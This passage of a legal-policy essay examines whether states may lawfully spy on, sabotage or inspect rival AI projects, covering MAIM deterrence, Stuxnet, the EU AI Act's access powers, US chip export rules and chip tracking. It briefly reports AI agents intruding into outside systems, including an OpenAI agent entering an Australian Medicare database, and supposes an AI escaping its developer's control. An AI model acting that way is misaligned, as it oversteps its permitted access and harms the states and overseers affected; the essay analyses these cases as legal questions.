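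The threat of sabotage is also meant to give governments leverage to demand inspections. Threats got inspectors into Iraq several times, but a treaty obtained by an unlawful threat of force could be void.

### Spying, interference and destruction

International law has no general ban on espionage, although nearly every state punishes foreign spies under its own law. Copying a rival's model weights does not force its government to do anything, so the theft is hard to describe as intervention, and it is not a use of force. On most views, an agent who secretly enters the country to steal the weights violates its territorial sovereignty. States disagree about whether stealing them over a network from abroad also does.

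Interference that slows or corrupts a project without breaking anything is harder to classify. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen examine whether the United States could lawfully tamper with the data China uses to develop AI. They conclude that this would probably not amount to a use of force, and that no rule of international law bans cyber sabotage as such. But the tampering could be prohibited intervention if the United States meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a choice that international law protects. They would judge each operation separately, and they acknowledge that there is little state practice to rely on.

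By that test, sabotage under MAIM would be harder to defend than an operation that quietly slowed a competitor, because MAIM is meant to persuade a government to give up a project it would otherwise pursue. States are generally free to choose their own technology policy, and pressure designed to reverse that choice comes close to the coercion that the International Court of Justice described in the Nicaragua case.

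A missile strike on a data centre is a use of force. Many governments, including that of the United States, would also consider a cyber operation a use of force if its physical effects resembled those of a bomb. France has said that even an operation without physical effects might qualify.

The UN Charter also bans threats of force. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that a state's declared readiness to use force is unlawful if the force itself would be. A public policy of bombing data centres could therefore violate the Charter before any attack took place, unless the threatened strikes would be lawful self-defence. This complicates a strategy of deterrence, which depends on rivals knowing the consequences in advance.

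### Stuxnet

The closest precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges (probably about 1,000) at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. American newspapers, citing officials, later attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has formally admitted responsibility. David Abecassis notes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected. Iran replaced the damaged machines and continued to enrich uranium.

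The first Tallinn Manual, an unofficial 2013 guide to the law on cyber operations, classes Stuxnet as a use of force. It records disagreement about whether Stuxnet was serious enough to be an armed attack, which would have given Iran a right of self-defence. But Corn and Jensen point out that no state, including Iran, has ever called it a use of force.

Iran may have held back to play down the damage or to avoid pressure to retaliate, so its restraint does not show that it thought the operation lawful. The United States and Israel offered no legal justification, and the silence on all sides is as weak a guide to the law as it was after Israel's 2007 strike in Syria. Iran's restraint does suggest that a victim may let covert destruction pass without treating it as the start of a war, as the case for MAIM requires.

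### Is sovereignty a rule in cyberspace?

Governments disagree about whether a cyber operation that involves neither force nor coercion can violate a state's sovereignty. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts their positions into three groups.

France and the 55-member African Union hold that a state acts unlawfully whenever it enters computer systems on another state's territory without permission, even if it damages nothing. Most Western governments also treat sovereignty as a binding rule, but find a violation only if the operation causes physical damage, stops something from working, or interferes with functions that belong to government, such as running an election. The second edition of the Tallinn Manual takes this view too.

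Britain has said since 2018 that it does not accept sovereignty as a separate rule in cyberspace. It relies instead on a broad interpretation of non-intervention. The United States said in 2021 that a cyber operation may violate international law "in certain circumstances", but took no position on whether sovereignty is a separate rule.

The table applies these positions to the three kinds of act.

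| Act | Does it violate sovereignty? | Is it prohibited intervention? | Is it a use of force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a rival's model weights over a network | Yes for France and the African Union; probably not for most Western states; no for Britain | Usually not, because it compels nobody | No |
| Disrupting or corrupting a project without physical damage | Yes for France and the African Union; for most Western states, only if something stops working; no for Britain | Yes, if the aim is to force a change of policy | Probably not |
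| Destroying chips or buildings | Yes for almost every state that accepts the rule | Probably | Yes, if the damage is serious |

Kurosaki attributes the British and American positions to their interests. Both countries have powerful intelligence agencies that regularly enter foreign networks, and a strict rule would make many of those operations unlawful. In 2015, intruders whom American officials linked to China copied the background checks of more than 21 million people from a US government office. A former head of the CIA and the National Security Agency called this "honorable espionage work".

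Kurosaki argues that the same tolerance now leaves American and British AI projects exposed. If a foreign agency copied the weights of an American model, the model would still work normally and nobody would have coerced the American government, so neither country would have a clear basis for calling the theft unlawful. Hidden tampering would pose a similar problem, because the victim might be unable to prove damage for months or years.

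Yet both governments increasingly treat these assets as vital to their security. In January 2025 the United States introduced export controls on the weights of advanced models, though it rescinded them in May. Britain is one of 24 signatories to the declaration of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, which promises to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". But if foreign intrusion is not a legal wrong, the victim can respond only with acts that were already lawful, such as expelling diplomats or imposing sanctions.

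Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the French and African position. He acknowledges that custom is not decided by majority vote and that China and Russia, which both defend cyber sovereignty, are often accused of violating it. Relying on the Nicaragua judgment, he replies that a state which breaks a rule but denies doing so leaves the rule intact. This argument works fairly well for China and Russia, but not for Britain, which openly disputes that the rule exists. It is therefore probably too early to say that unauthorised access alone is unlawful.

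A stricter rule would also restrict the countries that adopted it. The United States could complain about Chinese intrusions into its laboratories but would have to stop its own intrusions into China's. MAIM depends on those intrusions because each side has to watch the other's projects closely enough to know when to act.

### Countermeasures need a prior wrong

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take to make a wrongdoer comply with its obligations. The rules appear in the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which courts often treat as customary law. The victim must usually call on the wrongdoer to comply before taking countermeasures. These must be proportionate and as reversible as possible, must end once the wrongdoer complies, and may not include force.

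The main difficulty in justifying sabotage is identifying what the rival did wrong. Corn and Jensen conclude that in most cases AI research would not be an unlawful intervention against another state, and so would not entitle that state to take countermeasures. No treaty in force limits how capable a model may be, and a country does not break an obligation merely by overtaking another.

The legal case for sabotaging a rival's AI project is weaker than the case for Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges. Iran was then violating binding Security Council orders to stop enriching uranium, so there was at least a prior breach of international law to which a countermeasure could respond. The countermeasures argument would still have failed if Stuxnet was a use of force, and the United States or Israel would also have had to explain why it was entitled to respond on its own.

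Druzin and colleagues argue that human rights law requires states to regulate AI and to cooperate with each other against the threat it poses. If this duty exists, breaching it might be the prior wrong needed to justify countermeasures. But the breach would wrong people everywhere, and lawyers disagree about whether a state that has suffered no particular injury may take countermeasures on their behalf.

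A state would have a stronger claim if a foreign company's AI agents broke into its computers and the company's government knowingly let them continue. The International Court of Justice held in the Corfu Channel case of 1949 that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used to violate the rights of other states. Britain doubts that a specific rule to this effect exists yet for cyberspace. If it does, the injured state might be entitled to disrupt the servers running the agents until the host government acted, but it could hardly use the incident to justify wrecking an unrelated training run.

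### Necessity and an uncertain catastrophe

A plea of necessity does not require the other state to have done anything wrong. Under Article 25 of the same articles, a state may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". The breach must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state, and a state cannot rely on necessity if it helped create the danger.

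Human extinction would be grave, but a state would struggle to show that it is imminent and that sabotage is the only way to prevent it. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that environmental dangers had entitled it to abandon a dam project on the Danube. The Court accepted that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain enough to happen, but found these dangers too uncertain and thought Hungary could have dealt with them in other ways.

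That judgment helps supporters of sabotage, because they would not have to show that the disaster was days away. They would still have to show that it was close to inevitable, and AI researchers disagree widely about that. A rival could also point to negotiations, export controls and better defences as alternatives. If both governments were racing to build superintelligence, each would have contributed to the danger it cited.

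A plea of necessity would be much stronger once an AI system had escaped its developer's control and was doing serious damage in other countries. In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began spilling oil. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. The International Law Commission later cited this as an example of necessity. A government that shut down copies of a runaway system on foreign servers could make a similar argument, because the harm would already be visible and the response would be aimed at its source. However, the *Torrey Canyon* was a wreck that its owner had given up trying to save, unlike a foreign data centre.

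### Is building an AI system an armed attack?

Only self-defence could justify a state physically destroying another's data centre without the Security Council's approval. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can be considered "an act of war", and that sabotage would be a proportionate response. Scher and colleagues rely on a similar argument in their draft treaty.

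Under the UN Charter, the right of self-defense requires an armed attack, and the Charter does not use "act of war" as a category. In Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice distinguished armed attacks from lesser uses of force by their scale and effects. Training a model uses no force against anyone. The Soviet Union gained the means to destroy American cities after its first nuclear test in 1949, but acquiring the bomb was not an armed attack on the United States. Corn and Jensen consider it extremely unlikely that China's development of AI would amount to an armed attack or an imminent one.

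Hendrycks and Khoja could reply that nuclear weapons left the United States able to retaliate, while superintelligence might make retaliation impossible. Israel made this last-chance argument about Iran in 2025, and it requires evidence that the rival has decided to attack. A company's wish to build the most capable model is not evidence of such a decision. If the danger is that the developer will lose control of its AI, there may be no intention to attack anyone.

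A government would have a much better claim to self-defence if it had reliable intelligence that a rival was about to use a new AI system to disable its nuclear forces. The threat would then be a planned attack, and the government could lawfully act against the system if less force would not be enough. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage, but a state that relies on self-defence must report its action to the Security Council, so it cannot remain anonymous.

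### Seeing the danger in time

A sabotage policy depends on accurate knowledge of a rival's progress. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that governments could get this knowledge by counting chips and data centres, because a new algorithm might matter more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors.

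Arnold describes two possible mistakes. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a superintelligence project and sabotage it needlessly. Or they might overlook a real breakthrough until it was too late. Fear of the second mistake makes the first more likely, because a government that believes its survival is at stake will not want to wait for better evidence. Spying could also raise tensions, since an agent sent to measure a rival's progress can also steal the research. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* similarly questions the assumption that great powers will recognise the threshold of superintelligence before a rival crosses it.

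Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for communication and verification would reduce the risk. They are right that the uncertainty comes from the race. But a settled policy of sabotage makes errors more dangerous, because a government that misjudges its rival may attack it.

Inspections would help, but Abecassis argues that a government would need them to know when a rival had crossed the line, and could get them only by threatening to punish a crossing it could not detect without them. It might have to threaten things with no clear link to dangerous AI, which would look much more like blackmail than self-defence.

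### Where to draw the line

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear missile launch is a single event that the victim can usually see and attribute. AI improves gradually, so a developer could keep taking small steps, none of which seemed serious enough to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest an intelligence recursion, in which AI automates AI research, as the threshold for sabotage. Abecassis thinks this is too late, because automated research might produce a decisive advantage before a rival could respond, and the same models would already be doing ordinary programming. He would set the threshold much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence,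 which would leave time to act.

They also deny that deterrence needs a precise threshold. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. If a government misunderstood the warnings, a mild act of sabotage could make clear that it had gone too far.

This is a reasonable answer about deterrence, but a vague line is much less useful in law, because a government accused of wrongdoing can ask which obligation it broke. Using sabotage as a warning also assumes that the victim will recognise it as one. The victim may instead mistake it for an equipment fault and miss the warning, or mistake it for the start of a war and respond far more violently than the saboteur expected.

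### Delay and escalation

Even successful sabotage might not stop a project for long. Abecassis argues that developers could restore an earlier saved version of a model and that attacks would rarely reach all of a country's chips. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but never stopped either. He expects governments that want more than a delay to threaten broader punishment, which would carry a greater risk of war.

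Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a government would carry out such threats against a nuclear power. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might rather risk American dominance than attack an American project. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) also question the deterrent effect in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as arguing that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well continue.

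Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money and time protecting its project, leaving less for research. If it rejected negotiations and kept fortifying its data centres, other governments would have clear evidence of its belligerent intentions.

Treating protection as evidence of hostility seems dangerous. A company has good reasons to secure its models against criminals and terrorists, and a government that has just suffered sabotage would naturally try to prevent more. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over racing but warns that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. Weak security would avoid this highly unstable situation, but it would make it easier to steal the models that MAIM is meant to keep from causing a catastrophe.

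In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney roughly estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China would delay American development by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The result is sensitive to his guesses, falling to 15% if all three are ten percentage points lower and rising to 39% if they are ten points higher.

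### Reassurance instead of threats

Some researchers would rather reduce the fear that might lead to sabotage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) suggests that the United States could try to convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, by making public commitments, changing how its government makes decisions about AI, or training its models to respect other countries' sovereignty. Rivals unsure whether AI could give anyone total dominance might need only modest reassurance to decide against a preventive war.

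Patell and Guest acknowledge that promises become less credible as the possible gains from breaking them grow. A government that can safely ignore every other state has little reason to worry about its reputation, and new leaders may not keep earlier promises. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) therefore puts more weight on making the American AI industry resilient, so that an attack would achieve less. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint.

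These approaches are easier to reconcile with the Charter, because a state may protect its own computers and limit its own conduct without anyone's permission. But resilience conflicts with MAIM, which requires each side's projects to remain vulnerable. A well-protected American data centre might reassure the US government but alarm China's, especially if China could no longer see what was happening inside.

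## European and American rules that reach AI work abroad

Most frontier AI developers want European customers, and nearly all need chips that depend on American technology. The European Union and the United States can therefore demand information from foreign companies as a condition of doing business, whether or not their governments agree. Under its AI Act, the EU has been able to enforce demands to test foreign models since August 2026. The United States uses export controls, which still apply to a chip after its sale and now also cover some customers who rent it.

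### The representative inside the Union

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks, on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have the strictest duties, including testing for misuse, protecting the model from theft and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

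Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before releasing a model there. The representative checks that the developer has prepared the required technical documents, keeps copies for ten years, and gives them on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. Developers of free, open-source models need no representative unless the model poses a systemic risk.

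The Commission can therefore send its demands to a representative in Europe. But the representative may be a specialist firm that has never seen the model and has only the documents the developer sent it.

### Documents, tests and source code

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, along with anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. A panel of 60 independent scientists can ask the Commission to make such a demand.

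The AI Office can test a model itself, or have independent experts do so, if the documents are not enough or it wants to investigate a systemic risk. *Article 92* lets the European Commission request access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests to the model, or by other technical means, including the source code. The Commission must state its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing.

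*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) explains how far this access can go. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during testing. Its testers may get every level of access that the developer's employees have, and the developer may not impose technical limits that would seriously hamper the test. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity, so that the developer cannot learn the test questions and prepare its next model for them.

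On paper, these powers go much further than managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention. They also create a risk that thieves will steal the weights from the Commission's testers. The regulation requires outside experts to follow security protocols and lets a developer question their independence. But the developer cannot refuse access just because it distrusts the Commission's computers, and would have to challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

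### From a fine to a recall

Article 93 lets the Commission order a developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can negotiate first and make the developer's promises binding. In urgent cases, the July regulation lets it keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if an apparent violation risks serious damage.

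Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for violating the Act, giving misleading answers, refusing access to a model or ignoring an order under Article 93. The fine can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer must have at least 21 days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings.

Exclusion from the EU market is usually a greater threat than a fine. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, a fifth of it from the EU, the largest possible fine would be €1.2 billion, but leaving the EU would cost €8 billion in sales every year. Exclusion would also hurt European businesses that had built products on the model, so the Commission would probably hesitate to order it. If the developer had published the weights, a recall could not retrieve copies already downloaded.

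### The first requests

In the spring of 2026 the European Commission still depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos.

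The Commission's power to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August, shortly after several incidents in which AI agents entered external computer systems. Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) gives the date as 29 August.

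One set of requests concerned safety and security, including how developers protect their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that it had written to leading developers (*EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 2026). A second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks. Chinese companies also received requests.

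The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but the AI developers had to answer them because Article 101 allows fines for failing to answer a request under Article 91, as well as for giving a misleading answer. In some other areas of EU law, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a misleading answer.

On 11 September a European Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself.

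In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. By early December it did not appear to have fined a developer, restricted a model or demanded access under Article 92. The requests have therefore shown that it is willing to question foreign companies, but not yet that it can get their weights or source code.

### Why the Commission cannot search a laboratory in California

For AI systems, which are products built on models, Article 75a lets the AI Office inspect a provider's premises and interview people, according to Mondaq. Articles 91 to 93 give it no similar power over the models themselves. Even Article 75a could not authorise European officials to enter a building in California, because enforcement jurisdiction normally stops at the border. They could visit a company's Dublin office, but the chips and training records would probably be elsewhere.

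The Commission instead orders the company to produce the evidence, and can punish it in Europe if it refuses. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, the United States can similarly compel American cloud companies to hand over data they control on foreign servers.

It is less clear whether Commission officials may log in from Brussels to a computer in Texas, since the company would have consented but the American government would not have. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which the United States and most EU members have joined, lets investigators retrieve data stored in another party's territory with the "lawful and voluntary consent" of someone entitled to disclose it. But that rule concerns criminal investigations, and consent given to avoid a fine of 3% of turnover is hardly voluntary. The developer could avoid the question by putting a copy of its model on a European server.

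A foreign government can also forbid a company to cooperate. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If China counted the AI Office as such a body, a Chinese developer might have to choose between breaking Chinese law and losing its European customers.

The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, or systems used only for military or national security purposes. Virkkunen says its rules cover a model's whole life cycle, and a developer that plans a European release has to assess risks early. But a company that trained a dangerous model for its own use, or released it only outside Europe, could probably avoid the Commission's oversight.

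Companies with no business or assets in Europe can also ignore its fines. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, built its database from photographs people had posted online. France's data protection authority fined it €20 million in 2022 and another €5.2 million the next year for failing to comply. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that European law did not apply to it. Frontier developers would have a much weaker case because they sell to millions of Europeans.

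### American objections

The US government has objected to European technology rules since before the Commission could enforce these ones. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. That April, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code of practice that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. In December, the US Trade Representative's office accused the EU of harassing American companies with lawsuits, taxes and fines. It threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several, including the French AI developer Mistral.

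The American complaint is partly that the rules discriminate, since most of the companies affected by the strictest ones are American. But the rules apply equally to Mistral, and the Commission has also questioned Chinese developers. Subject to its trade agreements, a state may generally set safety conditions for products sold on its territory, and a foreign company can avoid those conditions by not selling there.

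The objection is stronger when a European rule affects people outside Europe. A developer is unlikely to train a separate frontier model for Europe, so if the Commission required changes to the model itself, Americans might also receive the altered version, even though they cannot vote out the officials who ordered the changes.

The United States is also applying pressure. The Commission might settle for weak promises from developers if enforcing the AI Act would lead to American tariffs whose cost to European exporters outweighed the gain in safety. Market access therefore gives a government the most leverage when the company needs its market and the company's home government cannot easily retaliate against its exporters.

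### Checking exported chips

American export rules apply to controlled chips wherever they are. The rules also cover many foreign-made chips produced with American technology, including those that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, can make an export licence depend on who will use the chips and for what.

BIS sends officials abroad to check on buyers. Before a sale, they may visit a buyer to see whether it is a real business with a plausible need for the goods. Afterwards, they may return to confirm that the equipment is still there and, as far as they can tell, that the buyer is using it as promised.

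Visits by American inspectors need the host government's permission. Under an understanding reached in 2004, China's Commerce Ministry arranges checks in China and sends its own officials along. Even if the buyer's contract promises to admit American inspectors, a private company cannot consent on China's behalf to foreign officials working on Chinese territory. In 2022 American officials complained that the ministry had blocked checks for about two years.

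BIS responded that October by attaching consequences to the delays. If a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would start the process of adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes American exports to the company slower and harder. After another 60 days, BIS would start moving the company to the Entity List, which can cut it off from American technology almost entirely. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) describes this as automatic consideration for both lists. Officials said that a host government's sustained lack of cooperation would itself be grounds for a listing, and Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) notes that they had China in mind.

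China soon allowed more checks. In December 2022 BIS removed 25 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List after completing checks on them, and moved nine Russian ones to the Entity List because Russia had not cooperated. BIS could respond to refusals alone and on a schedule, whereas inspectors in Iraq and North Korea had to wait for the Security Council or another body to respond to each one. But BIS penalises the company even if only its government refused the check, and the penalty has less effect once the company can buy good enough chips at home.

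In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued a rule that moved some checks on AI chip sales to China to the United States. Before certain chips are exported, an independent US laboratory must test them to verify that they are no more powerful than the seller claims. The Chinese buyer must also show that its security procedures are adequate, but once the chips are in China, checking how the buyer uses them still requires the Chinese government's cooperation.

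### Chips for rent in third countries

A Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could still rent their computing power. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), the law firm's account of guidance issued in May, selling advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary requires a licence. But if a Malaysian company owned the chips and rented out their computing power, the Chinese customer received no goods, and BIS had long advised that its export rules did not cover the service of providing computing power.

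It reversed this position in a rule released on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across several buildings.

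The limit is low for a rule about frontier AI. At the speeds assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, 750 of these chips would take more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule will affect many customers who are not training frontier models. It exempts data centres that serve restricted customers only with systems for recommending products or content.

The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts using them for a restricted customer, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already provide significant computing power to such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

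BIS can collect the information it wants without visiting the data centre, because suppliers must keep records of how an operator checks its customers and their owners. If the operator refuses to provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An operator in Johor can lawfully turn away an American official, but its supplier may then be unable to send it more chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers non-Chinese customers that train models for a Chinese company.

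The United States now requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because it thinks buyers there are more likely to divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report to the Bureau of Industry and Security every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. The Commerce Department has threatened import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

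The American government may lack the power to do all this even under its own law. WilmerHale points out that BIS asked Congress for a new law on remote access, which Congress has not passed.

The rule's basis in international law is also disputed. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment containing American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality, so the United States could not use them to claim authority over people abroad who controlled them. President Reagan lifted the measures in November without conceding the legal point. The same objection applies to a Malaysian operator renting its own chips to a Chinese customer.

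Yet the United States can achieve much of its aim without settling this argument, because a country is generally free to stop selling its goods. Singapore's government responded by starting talks with American officials about how legitimate businesses could keep access to chips, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. Shortly before the rule's release, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Malaysian officials can lawfully enforce that requirement inside Malaysia, so American pressure may produce better inspections than American officials could carry out.

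### China's response

Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* reports that China's foreign ministry condemned the rule on 17 November as economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", its usual term for foreign laws that reach too far abroad. The ministry objected in particular that the United States was interfering in China's trade with other countries.

China's commerce ministry threatened "countermeasures" but also asked for talks, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Limiting mineral exports would not legally be a countermeasure, since China is free to stop selling minerals unless a trade agreement requires it to continue. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen, The Straits Times reported that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States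 was due to expire at the end of November, and the countries' wider trade truce on 10 January 2027.

China has made its objection to long-arm jurisdiction less persuasive by claiming similar powers itself. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese export licence if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. It suspended the rule the next month as part of its trade truce with the United States.

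### Chips that report where they are

Some American politicians want to use the chips themselves for part of the checking. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to be able to verify the location of advanced chips. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built software for this that customers could choose to install.

A chip can prove roughly where it is by responding quickly to a trusted server. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within four milliseconds can be at most 400 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. Network delays can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer.

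This method would catch ordinary smuggling much better than it would catch renting, because a rented chip stays where it should be. Smugglers could also defeat the method by extracting the chip's key and putting that key in a device in Singapore. A chip that stopped responding might be in China or broken.

More ambitious designs would let chips enforce limits. A chip could run only while it had a valid electronic licence, or stop after a fixed number of operations until its owner obtained a new licence. It could also connect at full speed to only a limited number of other chips, making it hard to use for a large training run. The owner would not have to reveal its model, but would depend on whoever issued the licences.

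China has strong security objections to tracking chips and shutting them down remotely. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" in the H20 chip, citing American proposals to track chips. An enemy could use a map of chip locations to choose which data centres to attack. A remote shutdown could disable banks or hospitals during a crisis, and China could not easily prove that a hidden channel carried only location messages. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and argued that adding them would give hackers a way in.

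Those objections also serve China's interest in replacing American chips with its own. But the fear behind them is also reasonable, since the United States would hardly let its companies run important services on chips that Beijing could switch off. Letting outside experts inspect the design and giving the buyer's government a role in issuing the licences would address that fear better than a promise from BIS.

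### Is remote control a form of enforcement?

Remote control differs from an ordinary embargo because it affects property that is already in another country. If an American official had a Chinese company's chips in Shanghai shut down by remote signal, the effect would be much like seizing them. The Lotus judgment's ban on exercising power abroad "in any form" seems broad enough to cover such a shutdown. Most Western governments, though not Britain, would also call the shutdown a violation of sovereignty.

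A licence that expires is harder to classify. The American government would send no signal and would only decline to renew the licence, just as it may decline to sell more chips. But the owner would have paid for working hardware, and the government would have designed the expiry to enforce its rules. The arrangement would look more like a lease than a seizure if the buyer had known the expiry date from the start, but much more like enforcement if BIS cut short a licence that still had years to run.

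A private company that decides on its own to disable stolen goods exercises no government power. In 2022, Russian troops took about $5 million worth of John Deere farm machinery from a dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and someone locked the machines remotely after they reached Chechnya. Nvidia, however, would be acting for the United States if it disabled chips on BIS's orders.

The buyer's agreement is not enough, because it is not state consent. A host government that approved the import of chips, knowing what they could do, would have much less reason to complain. Smuggled chips would be the hardest case. The United States would have the strongest reason to disable them, but China would not have approved their import, which might not even have broken Chinese law.

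Checking a chip's location remotely is easier to defend than switching the chip off, because the check changes nothing and need not reveal what the chip is computing. France and the African Union might still object if a foreign government ran the check without permission.

### What Australia could demand from OpenAI

In 2026, an OpenAI agent intruded into an Australian database of health statistics. The intrusion involved an online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The victim was a state, and the agent's developer was in another country.

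Australia could learn from its own computer logs what the agent requested, but not why. It could ask OpenAI to preserve and hand over the agent's instructions, a full record of its actions and any data it had copied. It could ask whether that data had been used to train another model, demand that the data be deleted, and seek compensation for the cost of the investigation. To prevent a repeat, Australian experts would need to know which safeguard had failed and to test the repair.

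OpenAI might agree to much of this to protect its reputation, but Australia would find it harder to force the company to. Unauthorised access to government computers is a crime in Australia, even if the person responsible is abroad. But prosecutors would normally have to show that a person meant to gain access, and an AI agent may have done something that nobody at OpenAI intended. If the database contained only statistics, Australia's privacy law might not apply either.

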